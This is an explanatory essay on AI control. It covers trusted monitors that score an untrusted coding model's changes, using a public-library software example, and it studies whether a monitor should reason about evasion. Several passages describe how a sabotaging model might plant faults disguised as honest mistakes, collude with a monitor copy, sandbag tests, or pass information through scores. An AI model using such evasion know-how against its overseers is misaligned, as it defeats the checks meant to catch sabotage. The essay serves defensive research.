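# Monitoring untrusted AI models: must the monitor anticipate evasion?

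## What a monitor is asked to do when the model it watches is not trusted

Monitoring an untrusted AI model means having a second model check each of its actions, on the assumption that the first might be trying to cause harm. The untrusted model is capable, and it writes the code, runs the analysis and operates the tools. The trusted monitor is usually weaker, and its developers judge it unlikely to be scheming, that is, pursuing aims that it hides from its users. The monitor gives each action a suspicion score, which rises with the likelihood of sabotage. People then review as many of the highest-scoring actions as they can, and this number is called the audit budget.

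A model is "untrusted" when its developers have no good way to rule out that it is misbehaving, even if no one has caught it doing so. Their worry is misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. Misalignment can arise without anyone wanting it, because training may reward an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. The report cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators without making the answers any more correct.

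Computer security has long dealt with employees who hold a badge and a password but may be working against the firm. Firms limit what employees can access, keep logs and have someone check the work. These measures apply to everyone, because a firm cannot tell in advance which employees are honest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, proposes treating a model the same way, as an "untrusted insider".

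This approach is called AI control. A control protocol is a set of rules for using an untrusted model so that it cannot do serious harm even if it tries. The approach goes back to Greenblatt and colleagues in 2023. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a survey of safety for AI systems that act on their own, credits them with formalising the use of trusted monitors over untrusted workers. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists among its research questions how people can oversee AI systems that are "somewhat misaligned". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described the field as nascent.

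### An example: changes to a library's software

Suppose a public library runs its own software for loans, reminders and readers' accounts, and an AI model maintains it. A librarian writes a task description asking for reminders to go out three days before a book is due instead of one. The model submits a code change, which lists lines to remove and add. The monitor receives both and returns a score between 0 and 100. Changes with low scores go into the live software, while those with the highest scores wait for a programmer.

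For the reminder task, one would expect the change to turn a 1 into a 3 somewhere and perhaps add a test. If it also edits the code that checks readers' passwords, which the task description doesn't explain, the score should rise. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a settings file that both parts of the program share, so the score is used only to choose which changes a programmer spends twenty minutes reviewing.

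Sabotage is an action a model takes to harm the people it works for while appearing to do the task, such as planting a fault or deliberately doing poor work on something that matters. Intention separates it from an ordinary mistake. Shah and colleagues draw the same line between harm that a system knows its developer did not intend and harm that it causes without realising. The monitor sees only a task description and some lines of code, not the model's intentions, and a planted bug can look exactly like a careless one.

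A backdoor in code is a hidden way into a program that bypasses its normal checks. In the library, it might let an outsider open readers' accounts without a valid password while every visible feature kept working. Researchers also use the word in a different sense, for hidden behaviour that someone has trained into an AI model.

Steganography means hiding a message inside one that looks innocent. Unlike encryption, which makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists, steganography leaves the message readable to anyone who knows where to look and tries to keep everyone else from noticing it. An example in the library's code would be a harmless-looking passage that carried information from one model to another without the programmer who read it noticing.

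The response to a flag matters as much as the flag itself. According to Bengio and colleagues, the usual responses are logging the event, filtering or modifying the content, shutting the system down, and triggering a failsafe. The library's programmer can reject a change or ask for a new one. If the change looks deliberate, the programmer can take the model off the job and review everything it has already submitted. Code review allows time for this because a change to a reminder can wait. Bengio and colleagues point out that human review is often impractical where decisions come too fast, as in chat services with millions of users.

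They also describe automation bias, the tendency of people to trust an automated system more than it deserves. In the library, I would look for it more in the changes that nobody opens than in those the programmer opens, because it is tempting to treat a low score as proof that a change is safe.

The library should also be wary of training the untrusted model on the scores. Shah and colleagues warn that this could lead a model to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

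### Why the strongest model does not watch itself

The obvious objection is that the library has chosen the wrong monitor. If the untrusted model is the best programmer available, a second copy of it would understand its code better than any weaker model could. This is a serious objection. Shah and colleagues assume that supervising a more capable system is difficult, and that it becomes more difficult as the gap in capability grows. They conclude that human overseers will not be enough for sufficiently powerful systems and that AI has to help with the oversight.

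A second copy of the model might collude with the first. Collusion is secret cooperation between several actors, typically at someone else's expense, and here it would mean that the monitor recognised a harmful change but gave it a low score anyway. Shah and colleagues say that a safety argument built on supervision must hold even if the AI monitors are themselves misaligned and choose not to report. The two copies might not even need to exchange messages to collude, since training presumably gave the monitor the same aims as the worker. The library would then depend on the good intentions of the same model it needs protection from.

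A weaker model is easier to trust mainly because it is less able to misbehave undetected. If tests show that a model could not carry out a sustained deception even when instructed to try, its developers don't have to determine its goals. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues considered this argument from inability appropriate for the models of the time, but added that it might soon stop applying.

Test results are harder to trust for the strongest models. A model that can tell when it is being tested may perform below its real ability, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, were calling capabilities and behaviours that undermine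 control a major challenge to safety testing in practice. So the evidence for trusting a model tends to become unreliable at about the level of ability where the model would make a good monitor.

Cost is another reason for this. A monitor has to check every action, so using the most expensive model both to act and to monitor wastes money if most actions are harmless. Shah and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which a cheap system checks everything first and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable and expensive monitors. The library's arrangement is the simplest version, with a programmer as the expensive monitor.

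A weaker monitor's inability to hide a scheme is no evidence that it can detect one. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* describes trusted monitoring as useful but only partially effective against subtle backdoors. It notes that when the trusted model cannot understand the work, some protocols bring in an isolated copy of the untrusted model, with precautions against collusion. Where the monitor remains weak, it has to compensate with knowledge of the task, human support and, if its developers allow it, reasoning about what an adversary would do.

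### What the scores have to achieve

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags. Say the library's model submits 1,000 changes a week and its programmers can review 20. Nearly all the changes are harmless, so a threshold that flags 2 per cent of harmless changes produces about 20 reviews, which fills the week. A threshold that flags 5 per cent produces about 50, and the programmers cannot get to 30 of them. In practice, the audit budget determines the false-alarm rate that the library can accept. Because the programmers review only the 20 highest-scoring changes, only the order of the scores matters. Adding ten points to every score would not improve the monitor, since the same 20 changes would still come out on top.

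The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags. The library can't measure it from its ordinary work, because nobody knows which of last week's changes were harmful, and quite possibly none were. Someone has to supply changes known to be harmful.

A red team is a group of people or models who play the adversary to test a safeguard. Shah and colleagues describe control evaluations in which the red team prompts or further trains the model to attempt a harmless proxy for real harm, then observes how far it gets. For tests against malicious users, they recommend giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the testers do. The same reasoning applies to a model that has had months to learn how its work is checked.

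Suppose the library's red team writes 50 harmful changes and the monitor, at the threshold that flags 2 per cent of harmless ones, flags 35 of them. Its detection rate is 70 per cent. Whether that is good depends on what is at stake. If the untrusted model submits three harmful changes at once, and the monitor's success on each is independent of the others, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3 per cent. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7 per cent. A library that can undo any change, and that will retire the model the first time it catches one, may be content with the first figure. If a single leak of readers' records would be irreparable, the second figure is the one to look at. (Independence is a generous assumption in both cases: three similar changes will tend to pass or fail together. And a flag only helps if the programmer who opens the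 change sees what is wrong with it.)

The reliability of the 70 per cent figure also depends on how capable the adversary was in the test. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, including ability it might withhold. If the library's testers use a model to write the harmful changes, and that model holds back or has poor instructions, the changes will be clumsier than a real saboteur's, and the monitor will look better than it is.

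### A monitor that may not think about evasion

A developer might forbid the monitor to reason about how it could be evaded, because a written account of how to evade a monitor would help anyone trying to evade it. This rule is the restriction, and a monitor that works under it is a restricted monitor. In the library example, the restricted monitor can still notice that a change to the reminders touches the password code and report that the task doesn't explain this. It can't consider how a change would look if its author knew about the monitor and wanted a low score.

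How much this hurts depends partly on how the monitor scores actions. Anomaly-based scoring measures how unusual an action is compared with normal behaviour, which requires no assumptions about an adversary. Adversarially informed scoring measures how much better an adversary's aims and methods explain the action than normal behaviour does. A saboteur has some choice among harmful changes and is likely to prefer those that look ordinary, so one might fear that a monitor that does not account for evasion will miss the cases that matter most.

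A fair measure of how much a monitor loses under the restriction compares detection rates at a fixed audit budget, since any monitor can catch more by flagging more. In the library example, the restricted monitor still has 20 reviews a week, and the loss depends on whether it flags 34 of the red team's 50 changes or 10.

The other question is whether a safety argument that relies on the monitor still holds after that loss. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers usually write it, and they or a regulator may use it to decide whether to deploy the system. One kind of safety case relies roughly on the claim that overseers would notice anything harmful the model produced and stop it in time. For the library, the claim would be that the model cannot do serious damage through its code changes, because the monitor flags enough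 of the harmful ones and a programmer rejects them.

The answer to this second question depends on how much the library's argument relies on the detection rate, as well as on the size of the loss. If the argument needs a rate of at least 65 per cent, it fails when the rate falls from 70 to 60. But if it rests mostly on the model having no access to readers' records, it might still hold after a fall from 70 to 40.

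Such an argument is hard to judge. Casper and Mindermann observe that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. The library's programmers read only 20 of each week's 1,000 changes, so the safety argument for the other 980 rests almost entirely on the monitor's scores.

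## Deciding what the monitor may reason about

A rule that keeps the monitor from reasoning about evasion may seem odd, since catching evasion is the monitor's job. The argument for the rule is older than trusted monitoring and applies to highly advanced AI in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, argued in *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, that developers should never run a computation that is searching for ways to hurt them.

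Developers who want to keep an AI off the internet can disconnect its computers and count on the AI finding no other way out, but then they must have thought of every way out before the AI does. Yudkowsky worries that the AI may search a whole class of strategies that nobody imagined. Even if the developers had blocked every way out, they would find it hard to be confident of that, so the AI's failure to find one so far would be little reassurance. Yudkowsky adds that everything inside the computer follows from what the developers built, so if the AI is searching for a way around them, they chose to run that search.

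He would still disconnect the computers. Engineers put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor even though they don't expect the core to melt, and he wants barriers around an AI to be the same kind of precaution. If the AI tried to escape, the developers should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed.

### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sorts safety measures by what they assume about the AI. Directing an AI means getting it to want the right thing in some domain, so that whatever it finds there is acceptable. Limiting it means getting it not to think or act in domains where its developers have not aligned it. Opposing it means assuming that it would do wrong if it could, and trying to stop it. If someone accidentally connected a limited AI to the internet, it would do nothing with the connection because no one had approved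 that domain, whereas an opposed AI would use the connection, so its developers have to keep it offline. Yudkowsky prefers both directing and limiting to opposing, which he treats strictly as a fallback.

By this ranking, AI control is entirely opposition. Yudkowsky would presumably first advise against running an untrusted model at all. A developer that intends to run one anyway has only the fallback left.

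It is less clear how the principle applies to the monitor. A monitor that works out how someone could get a harmful change past it is, in a sense, searching for ways to defeat the library. Arbital's version of the principle allows such a search if the AI is aligned well enough for its success to be harmless. The library's trust in its monitor doesn't go that far, because it rests mostly on the monitor's weakness, which is little evidence about its aims. A strict reader of Yudkowsky would therefore limit what the monitor may reason about. On a looser reading, the principle concerns searches whose success does damage, whereas a monitor that finds a way past itself can report it and raise a score. The looser reading seems better as long as the monitor can only report the plans it finds.

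Yudkowsky's point about empty searches applies to the monitor either way. If the monitor looks for ways a model could evade it and finds none, the library has learned little, because the untrusted model is more capable and may try approaches the monitor never considered.

### An AI that cannot think about minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a much more drastic limit. A genie here is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks on request, and a behaviorist genie may model minds only through an approved class of models. The name refers to B. F. Skinner's behaviorist psychology, which avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads.

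Such an AI would find it hard to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It would also not create simulated people so detailed that they had experiences of their own, a danger Yudkowsky calls mindcrime. It would find self-improvement somewhat harder, and it would not reason about distant superintelligences that might try to influence it. It could still be extremely good with materials and technology, so the article treats it as one of the few restricted designs that might be both safer and very useful.

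The article calls the restriction very severe because it rules out obvious ways for the AI to learn what people value, even when it only needs to understand a command. Most of the other problems of building a safe genie would remain. Developers would also need a reliable way to detect whenever the AI was modelling a human, including when it modelled something humans had partly affected. People could instead approve each new subject before the AI thinks about it, but this would become unworkable if the AI proposed a new one every second.

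Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the Arbital page. He would find it shocking if people accepted "such a massive efficacy hit" for safety. He thought only an extraordinarily well-coordinated group or world would do so, and only after every reasonable alternative had failed. He also doubted that the limit would make the problem much easier. If developers could more or less control an AI only until it started thinking about people, he argued, something would be deeply wrong with it, and the flaw would probably harm them in some other way. He conceded that the idea might become relevant one day.

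Christiano's first objection is about an AI that does a broad range of work, and it applies only partly to a monitor. A monitor has one narrow job, so a library might accept losses there that it would never accept elsewhere. But part of that job is telling sabotage from accident, and some notion of the author's intentions helps with that. Christiano's second objection applies more fully. If developers believe that thinking about evasion would make their monitor dangerous, they have reason to doubt its scores on everything else.

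### Four strengths of the restriction

"The monitor may not reason about evasion" can mean at least four things, which leave the monitor with very different abilities. To compare them, suppose the library's untrusted model submits two harmful changes for the reminder task. The first, the password change, also edits the password code. The second, the quiet change, stays inside the reminder code and does what the librarian asked, but it contains a fault that the model planted because it looks like an ordinary mistake.

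A developer can keep evasion material out of the monitor's training data. The monitor can still reason about evasion, but it has less information to draw on. Its training data still covers how password checks work and what a reminder task normally involves, so it can flag the password change. It will be worse at catching the quiet change, because the data includes nothing about planted faults of that kind. The library could partly make up for this by describing such faults in the monitor's instructions.

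Another option is to leave the threat out of those instructions. The monitor keeps everything it learned in training, but at run time the library presents the job as ordinary code review. The password change should still score high, since any good reviewer would ask why a reminder needs it. If the monitor notices the fault in the quiet change, it will probably take it for a small, honest mistake and give it a modest score. This version is hard to apply consistently because asking for a suspicion score already reveals that someone fears sabotage. The library would have to ask for something else, such as how well the change fits the task.

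The third version, the most natural reading of the restriction, lets the monitor recognize suspicious changes but bans it from searching for evasion plans. A bank clerk can similarly learn to spot forged notes without learning to print them. The monitor may know that the author could be hostile, use whatever it knows about planted faults, and report that a change resembles one. It must not work out how to get a harmful change past itself and then reread the submission with that plan in mind. It can catch the quiet change if the fault resembles a known one, but will probably miss a new trick.

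The distinction between recognition and search is difficult to enforce. To decide whether an odd line of code is there on purpose, the monitor has to work out what the line could be used for, and the answer may be one step of a plan. A developer reading the monitor's written reasoning would have to judge whether each sentence was recognition or search, and would not see any reasoning the monitor didn't write down.

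The strictest version bans all modelling of other minds, as in the behaviorist genie. The monitor may not consider what the author wants or, strictly speaking, what the librarian wants, so it can only match the task description against the code as text. It can still run the tests, list the files that each change touches and compare the change with earlier ones. It can therefore flag the password change under a fixed rule that any edit to the password code needs a review. The quiet change gets through unless it fails a test or looks statistically odd. Probably no language model could comply with the ban, because training a model to predict what people write also rewards it for tracking what they mean, so a library that wanted this version would do better to buy a conventional code scanner.

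These versions restrict the monitor in two different ways, so they do not form a single scale. Keeping material out of the training data or the instructions limits the information the monitor has, while the bans on search and on modelling minds limit how it uses that information. A monitor with carefully filtered training data could still spend all its time planning evasions. Under all four versions the monitor can still catch the password change, so the restrictions mainly make quiet changes harder to catch, and how much harder has to be measured.

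### What filtering removes, and what it costs

Of the four versions, filtering the training data has the most direct experimental evidence, though nearly all of it comes from other subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without biology text that could be relevant to biological weapons. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. In one setup, a small classifier then reviewed some of these documents and restored those it judged harmless. The stricter setup skipped that review and removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

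On tests without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance on the removed subject. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, although *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, mentions slight losses in general knowledge under the stricter filter. The models also resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in, for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That was more than ten times the resistance of methods that suppress knowledge after training.

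However, when O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. This suggests that the library's instructions to a filtered monitor could describe planted faults. It also means that a filtered *untrusted* model with a search tool could look up what its training left out.

A filter can also damage neighbouring subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measures this damage as a compute penalty, the share of training computation that was in effect wasted, judging by how well the trained model predicts text on a subject. It reports that when the filter targeted biology, the penalty on medicine, chemistry and environmental topics was 7 per cent with a weak filter and 67 per cent with a strict one. General knowledge improved slightly, because other text replaced what the filter removed. The neighbours of evasion are computer security, debugging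 and code review, so a strict filter might do the most damage to the subjects the monitor most needs to know.

A monitor most needs to recognise things it has not read about, and the evidence on whether it can is mixed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Yet the filtered models' internal states still separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as those of unfiltered models, though they struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that a filtered model is mostly separating familiar from unfamiliar text.

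That would not help much with the quiet change, which consists of familiar code put to a bad use. Offensive language is perhaps a closer comparison than medicine, since it too is made largely of ordinary words. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to produce toxicity but also worse at identifying it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding toxic text to the training data made the model's internal representation of toxicity clearer. Without steering, the model became more toxic, but the researchers could then steer it to be less toxic than before. If sabotage behaves like toxicity, a monitor that has read about sabotage will be better at detecting it, though the analogy is too rough to rely on heavily.

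A developer might also filter the training data to improve the monitor's own character. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that read about misbehaving AI systems become more likely to misbehave. They posed thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, and a model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31 per cent. Leaving the data unfiltered and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1 per cent of the total, reduced it to 9 per cent. Choosing between two written options is very different from acting as a deployed monitor, but this evidence suggests that a developer worried about the monitor's character would do better to add good examples than to remove the material on evasion.

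It may also make more sense for the library to filter the worker than the monitor. Rathi and Radford suggest extending their method to text about the monitoring of models' reasoning and about honeypots, which are tests disguised as real chances to misbehave. The aim would be to weaken a model's ability to scheme, which is a reason to filter the worker. For dangerous knowledge in general, they propose giving the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. The library could similarly use a filtered worker and an unfiltered monitor.

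Such a division would not need two training runs from scratch. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, then restored the lost ability with further training that cost at most about $80 in computing time. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, given a suitable dataset. The dataset may be the main expense, since O'Brien and colleagues note that the one they used, along with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Being able to undo a filter this way is bad for someone releasing a model to the public, but it suggests that a developer who keeps control of the monitor can reverse a decision to filter.

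### Why the excluded subject comes back

Even with a thorough filter, the monitor can still infer what was removed. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that its developers want never to think about its own off-switch. According to Arbital, the world does contain an off-switch, so the best explanation of what the AI observes will include one. A general search for good explanations will tend to find it, even if no one approved the subject. Yudkowsky knew of no general way to prevent this by dividing the world into permitted and forbidden domains.

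The library's monitor is in the same position. Suppose it keeps a record of faults that programmers later find in accepted changes, and notices that they cluster just below the score that triggers a review. If an accidental fault lands in that band 20 per cent of the time, and a fault from an author aiming for low scores lands there 80 per cent of the time, each fault in the band multiplies the odds of deliberate evasion over accident by four. Five in a row multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024. If the monitor began by giving deliberate evasion one chance in 1,000, it would now put the chance at about 51 per cent. This treats the five faults as independent, which is a generous assumption. The monitor would reach this estimate by looking for the best explanation of the scores, without anyone having mentioned evasion to it.

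Some subjects are easier to exclude than others. Arbital suggests that an AI could perhaps ignore distant alien civilisations without much harm to the rest of its knowledge, because no aliens are visible and nothing else it knows depends on them. But every line of a code change reflects its author's choices, so the library would have to make the monitor worse at explaining code to keep it from thinking about what the author might be trying to do.

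Models can also learn from text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from fragments scattered through English documents. Deception is far more common in English text than French is. A filter might remove technical accounts of how to evade a monitor, but to keep a model from understanding that people hide what they are doing, it would also have to remove most detective fiction.

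### Whether the knowledge is too dangerous to allow

The best argument for the restriction is that knowledge of evasion helps attackers as well as defenders. If developers have wrongly trusted their monitor, it might use that knowledge itself or pass it to the untrusted model. Even a trustworthy monitor could leak it. If the monitor's notes are logged on the system that the untrusted model maintains, that model may be able to read them. The notes could also end up in a later model's training data.

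But the monitor's limited ability and access reduce much of the risk. A model too weak to sustain a deception is unlikely to exploit a clever plan, and a monitor needs no tools, no internet connection and no power to change code. The library can also restrict the monitor's output. If the monitor can output only a whole number from 0 to 100, each score carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits of information. A week's 1,000 scores then carry at most 832 bytes, roughly a paragraph of plain text. If the untrusted model never sees the scores and learns only which 20 of its 1,000 changes went to a programmer, the limit drops to about 138 bits a week, or about 17 characters. The two models would also need a shared code to communicate this way.

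The drawback of this containment is that a programmer with twenty minutes to review a change sees only a number, which doesn't explain why the monitor flagged it. Once the library keeps the monitor's written reasoning, its safety depends on who can read the log. The argument from weakness also stops applying as developers replace their monitors with more capable ones.

The untrusted model was probably trained on much the same public material as the monitor, so it would learn little from a general account of how people hide faults in code. But it can't look up which faults this particular monitor misses. The dual-use argument is therefore a weak reason to filter the monitor's training data, and a considerably stronger reason to keep the monitor from writing an account of its own blind spots where others can read it. The library still needs someone to write that account if it wants to know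 how good its monitor is, and even if a red team does so, the library will have to keep the account away from the untrusted model.

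## Scoring actions by how far they depart from normal behaviour

Under every version of the restriction, a monitor can still compare a change with earlier changes. Anomaly-based scoring expresses this comparison as a number, which a restricted monitor uses wherever it would otherwise reason about what an adversary might do.

The library would first collect examples of normal behaviour, say 15,000 changes that its programmers have accepted, and fit a probability model to 10,000 of them. The model gives p(x), the probability that normal work would produce a change x. Each new change gets the score −log p(x), so the least probable changes score highest. The library would use the other 5,000 changes to set the threshold. For a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, it would pick the score that 100 of them exceed.

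Suppose 90 per cent of past reminder tasks led to edits in the reminder code alone, 9 per cent also changed a settings file, and 0.1 per cent also changed the password code. With logarithms to base 2, the scores are 0.15, 3.5 and 10 bits. The password change scores highest, although nobody programmed the monitor to treat passwords as important. The quiet change stays inside the reminder code and scores 0.15, like most honest work. A finer model would score the individual lines, and a language model can do this because it assigns a probability to each fragment of text given what precedes it.

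The threshold's accuracy depends on how many changes were held back to set it. The typical error in the false-alarm rate is about 0.2 percentage points with 5,000 changes and about one point with only 200. With the smaller sample, a library that expects 20 false alarms a week could easily get 10 or 30. Both error estimates hold only if next month's work resembles last year's.

The record of normal behaviour must also be free of sabotage. If it consists of the untrusted model's own past work, any sabotage that nobody caught counts as normal. Using code written by people avoids this problem, but the model's harmless habits may then look abnormal because people don't write code that way.

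### When the most probable result is itself odd

A low score doesn't always mean that an action is typical. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) gives an example that amounts to tossing a weighted coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect the coin. Its score is 41.5 bits, while a sequence with the expected 75 heads scores 81.1. A monitor that flags only high scores would treat 100 heads as the most normal result.

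The typicality test corrects this by measuring how far an action's score lies from H, the average score of normal behaviour. The new score is |−log p(x) − H|. For the coin, H is 81.1 bits, so 100 heads lies 39.6 bits from the average and stands out. In the library, the test could flag a change in which every line was unusually predictable.

Zhang and colleagues consider the choice of typical sequences arbitrary. The usual justification is that these sequences are a small share of all possible sequences but together have nearly all the probability. Replacing one sequence of 75 heads in this group with the sequence of 100 heads keeps the group the same size and makes it slightly more probable, so by the same argument 100 heads is now normal and the sequence it replaced is an anomaly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that typicality tests succeed in practice mainly by compensating for errors in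 the model of normal behaviour.

### Intrusion detection

Computer security has used anomaly-based scoring for about four decades. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed building profiles of how people normally use a computer system and searching its logs for departures from them. She hypothesized that break-ins and other abuse would show up as abnormal use.

The main alternative to anomaly detection is misuse detection, which looks for traces of known attacks, as a virus scanner does. It raises few false alarms, and each alarm identifies a known attack, but it misses attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection can catch a new attack the first time anyone tries it, if the attack looks different from normal use. That suits a library whose untrusted model may well try something new. Anomaly detection also needs no list of known attacks, so there is no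 such list for the model to find.

The method works best where normal behaviour is narrow. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, recorded the requests that programs made to the operating system. To learn what was normal, they ran each program through as many of its ordinary uses as possible, and also traced what it did for real users. Short sequences of requests separated normal from abnormal operation well for several common Unix programs. Such programs do a limited range of things over and over. An AI model that maintains a library's software gets a different task each time, so its normal behaviour is much broader.

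In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so much research on anomaly detection in networks had produced so few systems in everyday use. They argued that machine learning is better at finding more of what it has already seen than at finding something new. Another problem they discussed was breadth. Network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities are common, and every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. An alarm also shows only that something is unusual, so the analyst must work out whether it is an attack. The library's programmer, who has twenty minutes and only a score, is in much the same position.

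### The same changes on a different scale

A better model of normal behaviour would not necessarily solve these problems. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) showed in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model can give different outliers depending on how the same data is expressed.

For a continuous quantity, p(x) is a density, or probability per unit of x. Suppose the library scores changes by how long the model took to write them, and normal times are known to follow exactly the curve p(x) = (1/20)e^(−x/20), with x in minutes and a mean of 20. A change that took 1 minute has a density of 0.048, and one that took 60 minutes has a density of 0.0025. The 60-minute change is the anomaly because its density is lower, by a factor of 19.

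An engineer might instead store the same times as logarithms, which is common for quantities that vary widely. If a function f converts the old scale to the new one, the density p(x) becomes p(x)/|f′(x)|. The density falls where f stretches the scale, because the same probability is spread over a wider range. For the natural logarithm, f′(x) is 1/x, so the new density is x·p(x). This gives 0.048 for the 1-minute change and 0.149 for the 60-minute change, so the 1-minute change is now the anomaly, with about a third of the other's density.

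In their one-dimensional example, Le Lan and Dinh replace each value with its cumulative probability, the share of normal values at or below it. On this scale, the 1-minute change is at 0.049 and the 60-minute change is at 0.950. The derivative of this transformation, f′(x), equals p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere.

| Scale | Density of the 1-minute change | Density of the 60-minute change | Which looks more unusual |
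|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 0.048 | 0.0025 | 60-minute change |
| Logarithm of minutes | 0.048 | 0.149 | 1-minute change |
| Cumulative probability | 1 | 1 | Neither |

The typicality test doesn't help on the last scale, because every score equals the average. Yet converting between the three scales loses no information. Le Lan and Dinh think that, given unlimited data, a sound method should pick the same anomalies on each.

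They also prove that a suitable change of scale can produce almost any ranking. With two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

This can cause trouble even when nobody has tampered with the scale. Le Lan and Dinh built a picture of 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them close to black, with about one in a thousand white and one in ten thousand a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but the method flags only the dark grey ones. The near-black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so both have a density of about 0.001, while the dark grey pixels have a density of 0.0001.

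Code is text, and relabelling separate pieces of text doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their proof doesn't apply directly to such data, though they note that the division of text into units is also arbitrary. Length raises a similar difficulty. Suppose one change has 10 fragments, each with a probability of 0.5, and another has 100 fragments, each with a probability of 0.9. The long change looks more unusual by total score (15.2 bits against 10), but the short one looks more unusual by score per fragment (1 bit against 0.15). The library has to choose between these two measures, and its record of normal behaviour alone doesn't determine which to use.

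### Why every score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues proved a more general limit. For practically any score that a monitor can compute from a single action, the score detects at least one abnormal source of actions no better than chance, even if the monitor knows the distribution of normal behaviour perfectly.

The proof relies on the fact that a score reduces an action with many features to one number, so many different actions share a score. Suppose 1,000 possible changes share a score and are equally probable in normal work. A new author submits only ten of these, each 100 times as often as in normal work, and otherwise behaves normally. The new author's work is clearly different, but it produces every score exactly as often as normal work does. A threshold that flags 2 per cent of normal changes will also flag 2 per cent of the new author's, so it does no better than choosing changes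 at random, even if the ten changes are harmful.

The general proof follows the same steps. Zhang and colleagues keep the distribution of scores fixed and move probability between actions with the same score. The proof only requires some real variety among those actions. In their illustration, points form a round cloud whose density depends only on the distance from its centre. One can move every point onto a single diagonal line without changing that distance, and no threshold on the density will detect the change.

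The proof doesn't show that real sabotage falls into the blind spot. Modelling the adversary also produces a score, so it doesn't remove the blind spot, but an assumption about the adversary can move it to actions that the adversary is unlikely to take.

Zhang and colleagues disagree with Le Lan and Dinh about why detectors fail in practice. The dispute began when image models trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the models. They argue that a collection of animals and vehicles would never contain a house number, so the true density of house numbers is zero, and no change of scale can raise it above the density of the animals and vehicles. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight noise gives every picture some probability, and that normal data may occasionally include anomalies.

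Le Lan and Dinh's assumption seems better for the quiet change. An honest programmer could have written the same faulty line by mistake, so its probability in normal work isn't zero. Zhang and colleagues themselves prove that no test can avoid all errors when normal and abnormal actions overlap like this.

### When normal examples are enough

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines under what conditions a detector can succeed after seeing only normal examples. Roughly, it defines detection as learnable if enough examples bring the detector's error rate arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

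Detection can fail even when normal and abnormal actions never overlap, because any finite set of normal examples fits infinitely many boundaries between the two. A detector that allows for all of these boundaries has to reject too much normal behaviour. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no detector can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) in every such case, where α is the share of abnormal actions. If one change in 1,000 is harmful, the limit is 0.000999, barely below the 0.001 error rate of a library that accepted every change.

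Detection is learnable if normal and abnormal actions are at least a known distance apart. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a normal example, and its accepted region grows as examples accumulate. Detection is also learnable if normal and abnormal actions don't overlap and their probability densities are smooth enough. However, developers can't always say in advance how many examples they will need, unless they also know a limit on how widely normal behaviour spreads.

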